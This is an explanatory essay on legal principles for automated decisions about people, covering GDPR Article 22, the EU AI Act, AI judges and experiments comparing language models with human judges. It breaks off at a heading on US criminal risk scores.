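# Principles for AI decisions about people: human final decision, contestability, traceability and equality before the law

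## The four principles and the law behind them

An automated decision is one about a person that software makes wholly or mainly. Banks use such software to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applicants, insurers to approve treatment, and public agencies to pay benefits or look for fraud. Often the software gives only a score or recommendation and an official decides, which is called decision support. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed four principles to govern these uses: a human should take the final decision, the person affected should be able to contest it, the decision should be traceable, and the law should treat people equally. All four are older than computers, but people still disagree about how much they require when software does most of the deciding, and whether they protect anyone when an organisation meets them only formally.

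### A refused loan, step by step

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of €5,000 and is refused within a minute. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example of the decisions it restricts. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, describes the steps behind such a refusal: a company collects data, a model turns the data into a score, and a threshold turns the score into an outcome. The figures that follow are invented.

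In the first step, her application form supplies her income, rent and employment, and a credit bureau supplies her payment history. An employee could check at this point that the bureau's file is up to date and belongs to her, not to a namesake.

Analysts built the model before she applied. They chose what it should predict (say, three missed payments within a year) and which facts it could use, then fitted it to the records of earlier borrowers. People made every important choice at this stage, but without knowing about her.

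The model uses her data to calculate an 8 percent probability that she will default. An underwriter could then read that score alongside her file and add information the model lacks, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

If the lender earns €300 on a loan that a customer repays and loses €4,700 on one that defaults, it breaks even where the chance of default *p* satisfies 300 × (1 − *p*) = 4,700 × *p*, which gives *p* = 6 percent. A manager therefore sets the limit for approval at 6 percent, and the software refuses everyone above it. This policy is sensible for the lender, but if the model is accurate, 92 of every 100 applicants with her score would have repaid, so refusing her may still be a mistake.

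The consequence is a message on a screen and no loan. A reviewer could stand here too, and reopen the case if she complains.

A company that promises "a human in the loop" might mean a data checker, an analyst, an underwriter, a manager or a reviewer. Only the underwriter and the reviewer would weigh her case as a whole, and their review counts only if they can change the result. If nobody with that power takes a meaningful part, the decision is solely automated, and European data protection law restricts such decisions.

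### What each principle requires

*Human final decision* means that a person with authority to decide otherwise must settle the outcome. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) asks that humans keep the "final say or review" in credit, healthcare, employment, criminal justice and access to essential services. A final say and a review are quite different demands. In lending, a final say means that an underwriter decides on every refusal before it is issued, while a review may happen afterwards and cover only the refusals that applicants dispute. In both cases the person needs authority, information, competence and time, which together make up meaningful human involvement.

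*Contestability* is the affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. Even if the rules allow an appeal, the decision is not contestable when the applicant never hears about the appeal or when it takes longer than she can wait for the money.

*Traceability* means keeping records from which others can reconstruct how the lender reached its decision. For the loan, these would include the data and threshold as they stood that day, the model version, the score and the name of anyone who intervened. Keeping records is separate from explaining the decision, because a lender can hold all of these and tell the applicant nothing, or give her a plausible explanation that no record supports.

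*Equality before the law* requires that the same rules apply to everyone and that similar cases be treated alike. It is part of the rule of law, which requires those who hold power to follow public rules, give reasons, grant a hearing and accept independent review. A welfare agency owes all of this to the people it pays, while a private lender owes its customers much less. Discrimination law, however, also applies to lenders and employers.

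The principles depend on one another. To contest the refusal, the applicant has to know whether to deny that she missed a payment, that the debt was hers, or that the debt should count at all. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) lists the purposes for which law demands reasons, including due process, better decisions, respect for the people involved and the authority of whoever decides. It also argues that giving reasons serves largely to restrain human judgement, because people care about their reputation and their colleagues' approval and find later review uncomfortable. Software is not subject to these pressures. An explanation generated by a program may therefore tell the applicant what she needs for an appeal without making the original decision any more careful.

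The lender can give accurate reasons only if it keeps records. If it has retrained its model since the refusal and kept no copy of the old one, any explanation it gives her three months later will be partly a guess. Proving unequal treatment requires more records, because a single refusal, however well explained, cannot show that the lender accepted men with the same file. Someone must compare many decisions, recorded in the same form, along with the applicants' sex or ethnic origin.

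A human reviewer needs all this as much as the applicant does, because a reviewer who sees only the score can do little except repeat it. However, two underwriters with real discretion may treat identical files differently, so a stronger human role can weaken equal treatment unless someone compares their decisions too.

The four principles do not include accuracy. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) put it first among four benchmarks for HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used to predict reoffending. The others were fairness and equality before the law, transparency and accountability, and informational privacy and freedom of expression. The omission matters less than it seems to, because people want records and appeals largely to find errors. But a lender could follow all four principles and still use a poor model. Its applicants would then have good ways to correct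 bad decisions, but they would face many of them.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination law separates two ways of treating people unequally. The first, direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or nationality. Between 2015 and 2020 the British Home Office ran a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three levels of risk and used nationality as a factor. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) recounts how the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove challenged the tool in court. They argued that applicants of suspect nationalities received higher risk scores and so faced closer scrutiny. The Home Office replied that the tool only sorted applications and did not decide them, and that its use was lawful under the Equality Act. It withdrew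 the tool in August 2020, before a hearing, so no court ruled on the allegation.

Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in American law, occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Suppose the lender's model deducts points for part-time work. The deduction is the same for everybody, but in a country where most part-time workers are women, it will lead to more refusals for women. The lender may have a defence, for instance if it can show that part-time work predicts missed payments even among people with equal incomes, and that no milder rule would work as well.

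Removing the "sex" column from the data would stop the model from using sex directly but leave the part-time rule in place. Someone has to put the column back, at least for testing, to find that rule's effect. European law long made such testing difficult for the traits it protects most strictly, such as ethnic origin and health. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now lets developers and users of AI systems process such data in exceptional cases, under strict safeguards, when they need it to detect and correct bias. This permission does not require most of the newly covered companies and agencies to look for bias.

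### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

The legal rule against leaving decisions to machines began in France. The parliamentary text of the country's data protection bill, which the Sénat printed in its 1977–78 session, set a stricter rule for courts than for other bodies, a distinction that later law mostly lost. A court judging human behaviour could not base its decision even partly on automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality. This was much stricter than any rule that now applies to a bank. Administrative bodies and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the *sole* basis of their decision. The next article gave everyone a right to know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing whose results were used against them. Both articles entered the law of 6 January 1978, so human decision and contestability were both in the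 law from the start.

The European Union adopted the weaker formula. Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a qualified right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and "is based solely on automated processing of data". In its later bill to adapt national law to the directive, held in the archives of the Assemblée nationale, the French government described the directive's substance as strongly marked by the French model. This is a French government's view of French influence, and it concerns the directive as a whole, but Article 15 plainly resembles the French provision.

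The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, kept the rule as Article 22. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, treat the regulation as an extension and refinement of the directive, whose requirements few companies had met because the fines were so low. The GDPR's larger fines changed the incentives more than its wording did. Hoofnagle and colleagues also find in the regulation a clear preference for systems that keep humans involved.

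Palmiotto traces the rule to a fear that full automation injures human dignity and lets human decision-makers give up their responsibility. The GDPR's preamble adds concerns about inaccurate data, security and discriminatory effects. These concerns call for different remedies. A better model might fix errors, and a tired human reviewer might make them worse, but greater accuracy will not help if the problem is dignity.

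### What Article 22 requires

Article 22 applies to decisions about an individual that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. A legal effect changes someone's rights, status or contract, as when an agency refuses a social benefit. Refusing credit online and recruiting over the internet without human intervention count as similarly significant. European data protection authorities read "solely" to include cases where a person approves the result without meaningful review. They also read the article as a general prohibition, so a company must comply even if the applicant has never heard of the article.

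The prohibition has three exceptions. A company or agency may automate the decision fully if

- this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises it, or
- the person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards. These decisions may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. The preamble also mentions a right to an explanation, whose legal force scholars disputed for years.

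The "prohibition" therefore protects the refused applicant less than the word suggests. Her lender will probably argue that automation is necessary for the contract or that she consented to it on the form. If either argument succeeds, she can have a person review the refusal if she asks, but she has no right to have an underwriter consider her application beforehand.

The more serious limit is that the word "solely" is so narrow. Palmiotto studied migration and asylum systems and found that most of them assist officials rather than replace them, so the article does not cover them even though they can violate fundamental rights. The Home Office's defence of its visa tool depended on this distinction between sorting people and deciding about them.

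Other legislators have taken different approaches. Rijo reports that Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The new version permits significant automated decisions with safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data. California's rules on automated decision-making technology will impose duties on businesses from 1 January 2027.

### The AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention

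The GDPR regulates the use of personal data. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves, and places its heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone uses in this class, which the National Law Review summarises as including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Three of the Act's articles match three of the principles, in the amended text that the European Commission publishes online:

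- *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems can automatically record events, or logs, throughout their lifetime.
- *Article 14* requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it.
- *Article 86* entitles a person whom a decision significantly and adversely affects to an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

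Article 14 does not require a human final decision. Someone must be able to override the system, but nobody has to approve each result. Being aware of automation bias also does not remove it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act focuses on the systems' suppliers and does not adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. Article 86 reaches further than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because it covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a system. It would therefore still apply if an underwriter signed the refusal.

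Most of this is not yet in force. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their makers change the design significantly. If such a system is intended for public authorities, its suppliers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

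On the wording of the Act, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amended Article 113, which the compliance company Holistic AI reproduces, delays only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth chapter. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those delayed. A lender could therefore argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027, so for now an applicant is safer relying on the GDPR.

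The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed that day. Signing alone does not bind a state, and the treaty needed five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. States that join must ensure that affected people can get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to a competent authority. Each state may choose whether to apply these duties directly to private companies or address those companies' use of AI through other measures, so a welfare claimant has more to gain from the convention than someone applying to a private bank for a loan.

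### Three forms of a right to a human decision

These laws reflect a broader claim that people have a right to a human decision. *The right to human decision*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed this right. Many of the endorsements appear in ethics guidelines, which people cannot enforce in court. The endorsers also agree less than the list suggests because, according to the paper, the name covers three different rights.

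One is a right of appeal, where the decision is automated and a person who objects can take the result to a human reviewer. Article 22's safeguards take this form. It is the cheapest, since the lender needs reviewers only for disputed refusals, and the applicant must do the work of objecting.

Another is a right to opt out, which lets the applicant ask for a person to decide instead of software. She no longer has to be refused first, but she has to know beforehand that software would decide, and to guess whether a person would treat her better. The lender must keep enough underwriters for everyone who might ask.

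The strongest form excludes machines from certain decisions, whatever the person concerned would prefer. The 1978 French rule for courts came close to this. Exclusion means that individuals don't have to object, but it hurts people whom a human judges more harshly than a good model would.

All three assume that a human decision can be told apart from a machine's. According to the paper, this is probably not always possible, and mixed arrangements will probably make it harder. In the loan example, the underwriter may see only the 8 percent figure, have two minutes for the file and have to justify every departure from the threshold in writing. If the loan is then refused, the refusal carries a human signature, but lawyers can still dispute who made the decision.

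## AI judges: the arguments for and against a human final decision

Many judges now use language models, programs such as ChatGPT that write text in reply to a request, which raises the question of who really decided a case. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture that the law professor Eric Posner gave in April 2026, mentions surveys in which most American federal judges report using AI tools in some capacity. A few scholars would let such programs decide whole cases, but the rules set by courts and legislatures generally allow the software and require a human to make the decision.

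### What courts and legislatures have done

In Colombia, a mother wanted her autistic son's health insurer to stop charging fees for his therapies and to pay for his transport to them. The appeal judge asked ChatGPT legal questions about autistic children's right to health, and copied the questions and answers into the reasons for his judgment. The country's constitutional court, the Corte Constitucional, reviewed the case. Its *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and justified his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. Under the ruling, judges may use such tools if they disclose the use, check the answers and do their own reasoning about facts and law. The court ordered the judiciary's administrative council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, to send the judgment to every court in the country, and the council then published a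 plain-language guide, *ABC Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024).

The ruling depends on the order of events, which outsiders can hardly check. A judge who has half made up his mind and then reads a confident confirmation may not know whether his own view or the confirmation settled it. Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks who is responsible for an error in a judgment drafted with AI, the judge who signs it or whoever created the program. If the decision has to be the judge's own, the natural answer is that the judge is responsible.

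Italy has put the principle into a statute. Article 15 of *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025), known as Law 132, covers AI in the courts. Its first paragraph, quoted in Riva Crugnola (2026), reserves to the *magistrato* (a judge or prosecutor) every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders. Riva Crugnola calls this a *riserva di umanità*, a domain kept for humans. This is exclusion, the strictest form of a right to a human decision. However, the article does not specify how much of the thinking the judge must do, so a judge who signs a machine's draft after ten minutes has still formally made the decision. The council that governs Italian judges updated its own position on 22 July 2026, which La Magistratura (2026) describes as a "controlled opening".

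Private arbitration has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which administers disputes that the parties agree to keep out of court, launched an "AI arbitrator". According to Sinnott, it takes only construction disputes argued entirely on paper, and both parties must opt in. The parties submit their briefs, the program summarises them, the parties comment on the summaries, the program drafts an award, and a human reviews the draft (Mayer Brown, 2025). The association says that human arbitrators revise the result if needed and authorise it (AAA-ICDR). *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (KJK, May 2026) still described the service as limited to a narrow set of cases.

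Letting the parties correct the summaries improves contestability because they can do it before anyone has decided. The human role is harder to assess, because an arbitrator who starts from a finished draft is at risk of automation bias, and no one can tell from her signature whether she rethought the case or skimmed it. The association has also avoided the hardest disputes by excluding cases that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth.

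American appeal judges have mostly issued warnings about AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reproduces the court's comments on a trial judge who had told a newspaper how he used AI in an election case. The court quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", but gave no test for telling a substitute from an aid.

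### Arguments for a human judge

The obvious reason to want a human judge is that machines make mistakes. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, think this reason will wear thin as machines improve. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) they offer one that does not depend on errors, which they call role reversibility:

1. In a democracy, those who judge others must be open to being judged in turn, with the same consequences.
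2. A machine cannot stand trial or go to prison.
3. So a machine should not judge people, even if its verdicts are better.

One objection to AI judges is that they do not stand trial themselves. Its proponents take the criminal jury as their model, because a juror who convicts a neighbour knows that she could one day be the defendant. They accept that the objection would no longer apply if courts ever tried robots.

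The first premise is weaker than it looks. A federal judge with a salary for life is unlikely to face a street-level drug charge, so the reversal of roles is often only a legal possibility. If reversal matters because it makes judges humble, the premise depends on a claim about judges' behavior that may be false. If it matters for equality among citizens, a defender of machIne judges can reply that everyone who votes for a machine judge would be subject to it on the same terms.

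John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, starts from what a judge owes the person in court. His *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023) complains that the debate looks too much at whether outcomes conform to the law and too little at the process, including whether anyone answers for the decision. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale defends a similar position in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019). Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

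1. Whoever exercises legal power over a person owes that person the real reasons for the decision, and must answer for them.
2. Only someone who acts on reasons and can take responsibility is able to do this.
3. A machine can produce a text that looks like reasons, but it cannot take responsibility.
4. So a human must decide.

Tasioulas treats the loss of answerability as a drawback that could be worth accepting in some settings, so he does not rule out replacing judges with machines.

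Posner's lecture supports the third premise. He said that AI systems write plausible legal arguments, but that it is unclear whether those arguments produced their decisions. But the same doubt applies to judges, as his own experiments suggest. The argument then rests on responsibility. People can appeal against a judge, criticise her by name and in extreme cases remove her. They could also hold a ministry responsible for a machine it had chosen, as they do for a badly built bridge. So the argument shows only that some human must answer for the decision, even if a machine makes it.

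Reuben Binns, a computer scientist, appeals to what he calls individual justice in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, first published in 2020:

1. Justice requires that someone assess each case on its own merits.
2. A model treats a person as an instance of a pattern in earlier cases.
3. A human can notice a fact that nobody foresaw and see why it matters.
4. So individual justice needs human judgement.

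Binns has in mind people like the woman in the loan example, whose signed contract for a better job appeared in no field of the model. People generalise from earlier cases too, and an underwriter may do so more crudely than a model. Binns was also writing about systems that score a fixed list of facts, whereas a language model can read the contract. The experiments below give some reason to doubt that it would then make an exception for her.

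In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision Under International Human Rights Law* (2023), the international lawyer Yuval Shany argues for turning such concerns into a new human right. If a human decision is merely desirable, a government can give it up for speed or savings, whereas a human right would oblige it to justify each exception. But it would be hard to define a right whose breach depends on how closely an official read the file. Catholic World News reported that Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. His position is narrower than Shany's, since it would cover a prison sentence but not a refused loan, and oversight is a weaker demand than a human final decision. He also warned that granting AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, which is close to Tasioulas's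 concern.

### The case for a machine decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at Chicago, examined the usual justifications in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020): accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, individual treatment, and harm to others. He found that none of them supports a general right. His alternative is a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", and his case for it can be put like this:

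1. People's real interests are in accurate decisions, due process, privacy and freedom from discrimination.
2. Human discretion often serves these interests badly, and its failures are hard to detect.
3. For tasks within a machine's technical reach, engineers can test and correct it.
4. So for those tasks people should have a right to a good machine, enforceable in court, and no general right to a human.

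In statistics, a model is calibrated if, among people it gives an 8 percent risk of default, about 8 in 100 default. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If 4 percent of all borrowers default, a model that gave every applicant a 4 percent risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for distinguishing between them. Good average calibration also doesn't help an applicant whose file contains the debts of someone with the same name. Huq's right therefore has to include the other interests in his first premise, and someone must be able to prove a breach.

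In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Eugene Volokh proposes to evaluate AI judges only by their output. A panel of experienced lawyers would read opinions by human judges and by a machine without knowing which was which. If the panel found the machine's opinions at least as persuasive, Volokh would let the machine decide cases, whether or not it understood anything. This holds humans and machines to the same standard, since nobody inspects a human judge's mind either. But language models are especially good at writing persuasively, and a persuasive opinion can defend the wrong result or leave out the fact that should have decided the case.

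Courts have already tried giving AI a smaller role. Kieffaber (2026) describes a 2024 insurance case in which Judge Kevin Newsom, of a federal appeals court, asked why judges should not use ChatGPT to find the ordinary meaning of words. The question was whether "landscaping" covered an in-ground trampoline. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, reply that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the claim that a model's answer makes a ruling more objective. They have a point even if the models improve, because the judge still chooses which question to ask and whether to follow the answer.

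The best argument for AI judges may be that human judges are so inconsistent. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that a Colombian asylum applicant at the Miami immigration court had a 5 percent chance of success before one judge and 88 percent before another. Differences in the cases can hardly explain a gap of that size.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from several language models with sentences from judges. Nobody knows the correct sentence for a crime, so the study used the judges' average as its benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, and the study concludes that properly prompted models may sentence more accurately than judges. The result is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy. Someone who always gave a middling sentence would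 also beat most individual judges on this measure. And if judges as a group are too harsh on some kind of defendant, their average is too harsh as well.

### A war-crimes appeal

Posner and Shivam Saran tested a language model on an appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided in a controlled experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The appeal was based on a real war-crimes trial in The Hague. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal issue was whether he could be guilty without having "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

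The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received a precedent that required specific direction, which meant the conviction should be overturned, while others received one that did not, which meant it should be upheld. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. His character had no bearing on the legal issue. Spamann and Klöhn later ran the same experiment with law students.

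In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the materials to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 25 times in each of the four versions. The trial judgment and precedents were too long for the model, so it worked from summaries it had written itself. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences and regression results in the paper.

| Defendant | Precedent favours | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
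|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remorseful | upholding | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unrepentant | upholding | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Remorseful | overturning | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unrepentant | overturning | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Posner and Saran conclude that the model was a formalist, meaning that it followed the legal materials and ignored sympathy. The students resembled the model, but the judges were more influenced by the defendant than by the precedent.

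The table supports a more modest reading. Most of the contrast with the judges comes from the first row, where the judges' result is based on only about ten people, because the 31 judges were spread over four versions. The model also upheld about three quarters of the convictions that the precedent required it to overturn. Precedent influenced the model, but less than it influenced the students. Posner and Saran suspect that the model is biased towards upholding the lower court's decision.

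GPT-4o cited precedent in 99 percent of its opinions, against 61 percent for the judges. No judge mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, although it apparently affected how they voted. Three of the 31 judges reversed the conviction after giving reasons that supported upholding it, but GPT-4o never did this. The judges had only an hour, which may explain some of these slips.

Attempts to make GPT-4o more merciful failed. When Posner and Saran told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, it often acknowledged the defendant's good deeds and then dismissed them. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges should consider consequences and justice as well as rules, it upheld the conviction every time and gave policy reasons.

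They then reran the experiment 14 times with various models and settings. In 12 of these, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Eight reruns used models that could read the full documents, and sympathy had an effect in four of those eight, once in the wrong direction. The indifference to sympathy may therefore be partly due to the summaries, which could have removed the subtle details that made one defendant likeable.

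Posner and Saran doubt that the model is the better judge. If it were, they argue, the students who decided cases as it did would also be better judges than the professionals, which they find hard to believe. But students could be better at applying a precedent to agreed facts, which is all the experiment tested, and still be worse at running a trial or knowing when to doubt a witness.

### A car accident

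A war-crimes appeal is an unusual case, so Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with a more ordinary one. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 federal judges which state's law governed a car accident. The injured passenger had $750,000 in pain-and-suffering damages. Nebraska law would make the driver liable for all of it, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. Judges sitting in Wyoming had to follow a strict rule and apply the law of the place of the accident. Those sitting in South Dakota had a looser standard, which pointed to whichever state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers took this to mean the state where both people lived. Each judge also saw a version of the case in which either the passenger or the driver was more sympathetic.

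Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 the full file 200 times. It reached the legally expected answer every time, while the judges did so in 52 percent of cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 92. GPT-4o scored 90 percent and two other models only 50, so not all language models do well. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5, so there is little reason to expect companies' best systems to do worse on a task like this.

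Posner and Saran find a pattern in the judges' 52 percent, even though the figure is close to chance. The law required the Kansas cap for 46 percent of the judges, and only 31 percent applied it. Sympathy for one party or the other had no significant effect. The judges apparently disliked leaving a badly injured woman with a third of her damages, regardless of who she was.

Posner and Saran also doubt that all these departures were errors. South Dakota's standard lists several factors, and a judge who gave more weight to the place of the accident could defend that choice. If so, the gap between the judges and the machine is smaller than it appears from the figures. But judges who received identical files reached opposite results. In one of the South Dakota versions they split almost evenly, so whether a litigant won would have depended on which judge she was assigned.

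### How fair people find a robot court

Even a consistent AI judge might fail if people refused to accept its rulings. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that adjudication differs from other ways of settling matters because the person affected takes part by presenting evidence and arguments. On that view, a hearing before a machine that understands nothing would not let that person really take part. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested whether ordinary people agree.

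In the first experiment, in September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read a story about a man named John. He sought a refund for a camera, bail on a drug charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and he always lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was reached. In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

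Participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points, and an understandable decision raised it by 0.31. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points, a hearing raised the rating by 0.29, and an understandable decision raised it by 0.30. The hearing raised the algorithm's rating about as much as the human's, and any difference was too small to detect.

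The two gains together are about as large as the gap, so people found an algorithm that held a hearing and reached an understandable decision roughly as fair as a human judge who did neither. That comparison is fairly realistic, since many tribunals decide on paper and explain little. But people still found a human judge who did both fairer than the algorithm.

Chen and colleagues also found that beliefs about how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was explained more of the gap than beliefs about whether John had a voice or whether anyone understood him. They suggest that the gap could shrink or vanish as people see evidence that algorithms are accurate. But the bail story already told participants that the algorithm predicted "to a very high degree of accuracy", and many evidently did not believe it. Participants were also judging a stranger's case in a story, two years before ChatGPT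 appeared. And people can be wrong about fairness. For example, a polite hearing that never changes a result might raise these ratings without helping anybody.

### If the machine is more accurate than the judge

Suppose judges get 10 percent of cases wrong and a machine gets 5 percent wrong. Over 10,000 cases, insisting on judges would lead to 500 more wrong decisions. Anyone arguing for a human final decision would have to justify those additional errors.

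If machines were more accurate than human judges, the argument from machine error would no longer support a human final decision. The argument from individual justice would also lose much of its force, if the point of looking closely at each case is to get it right. A human reviewer might still catch a fact the machine didn't have, but if both have the same file, a less accurate reviewer who overrules the machine will usually make the decision worse. Human review would then work best where it brings in new information, so a hearing in which the person being judged can add to the file would matter more than a second look at the same documents.

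The argument from role reversibility still holds if AI judges make fewer mistakes than human judges, because it was designed not to depend on accuracy. The part of answerability that concerns responsibility also still holds. But keeping human judges for these reasons would then mean more wrong decisions, and a defendant sent to prison by mistake may find little comfort in knowing that the judge could in principle have changed places with him. Tasioulas's position is a better answer to this problem than an absolute ban, because it weighs answerability against other goods.

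The supposition only makes sense for some questions. A court can find out later whether a defendant it released came back for trial, but no later event will show whether seven years was the right sentence for manslaughter. Posner and Saran say there is no objective standard for deciding whether GPT-4o or the judges did better in the war-crimes appeal. When a legal question requires a value judgement, "more accurate" can only mean closer to what some group of people would have decided, and someone has to choose the group. This is perhaps the strongest reason to keep humans in charge of sentencing, and it will still apply as computing power grows.

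These arguments were mostly made with courts in mind, and not all of them extend to loans and jobs. Role reversibility hardly applies there, because a judge acts in the name of fellow citizens, while a bank that refuses a loan is declining to make a contract. People don't generally expect a loan officer to be someone who might need a loan. A welfare agency is like a court in this respect, because it exercises public power.

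The argument from answerability extends further, but in a weaker form. A refused applicant needs someone who will correct a false record and answer for discrimination, and the bank as a company can do that without having a person decide each application. The argument from individual justice extends furthest, since job applicants and borrowers have unusual lives as often as defendants do. For them it supports a right of appeal, which is a chance to add the missing fact and have someone reconsider. A human final decision on every application would add little for the people whose files were ordinary.

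Public opinion does not follow these distinctions closely. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the preference for a human was not significantly weaker when the decision concerned a $2,500 camera than when it concerned a prison sentence. That gives companies a practical reason to offer a human, even where the philosophical case for one is weak.

### Mercy and favouritism

Posner and Saran defend judges who depart from rules, arguing that such departures avoid absurd or cruel results and keep the public's confidence in the law. The car accident case is a good example. In the experiment, some judges avoided the cap on damages, while GPT-5 applied it whenever the file required it. In 2019, after the judges had taken part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it violated the right to a jury trial, which brought the law into line with the result those judges had reached.

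The driver could object to the same freedom. When the accident happened in Kansas and the court sat in Wyoming, the strict rule required the cap. Every judge applied it when the driver was the more sympathetic party, but only a third did when the passenger was. This difference may be chance, because each group contained only a handful of judges and sympathy had no significant effect overall. If it is not, the amount a driver owed depended partly on how sympathetic he seemed, which equality before the law is meant to prevent.

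The war-crimes appeal is more troubling. The remorseful defendant was a Croat and the unrepentant one a Serb, so the experiment cannot show whether the judges were rewarding remorse, which many people would call mercy, or nationality, which is direct discrimination. The two would look identical in the court's records, because the lenient judges gave only legal reasons. A Serb who suspected prejudice would have found nothing in the judgment to appeal against.

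A legal system can keep exceptions and still limit favouritism if it requires judges to write down the fact that justifies each one. The next person who shows the same fact can then claim the same treatment. This works well for a fact such as "the applicant has a signed contract for a better job", which a bank or court can apply to everyone. It works less well when a judge was moved by the person in front of her. Judges can also leave out their real reason, though someone who compared many decisions might still notice that one group received most of the exceptions.

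A machine could apply written exceptions more evenly than judges do, but people would have to think of those exceptions first. In his lecture, Posner said he wanted a human to "flip the coin" in cases that remain too close to call, so that people could dispute the result. A random draw would treat the two sides more equally, so his preference makes sense only if the judge gives reasons that the losing side can dispute.

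## Risk scores in American criminal courts: judges who can overrule the algorithm

Posner and Saran compared judges with machines that worked alone. American criminal courts mostly combine the two. Software estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime, and a judge sees the estimate before deciding. This kind of decision support formally satisfies the principle of a human final decision, because the judge can ignore the score. Researchers have run randomised trials and followed tens of thousands of defendants to learn whether that freedom leads to better decisions. Their results are mixed, but they give little support to the idea that a judge who can overrule a machine will reliably correct its mistakes.

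### How a score reaches the judge

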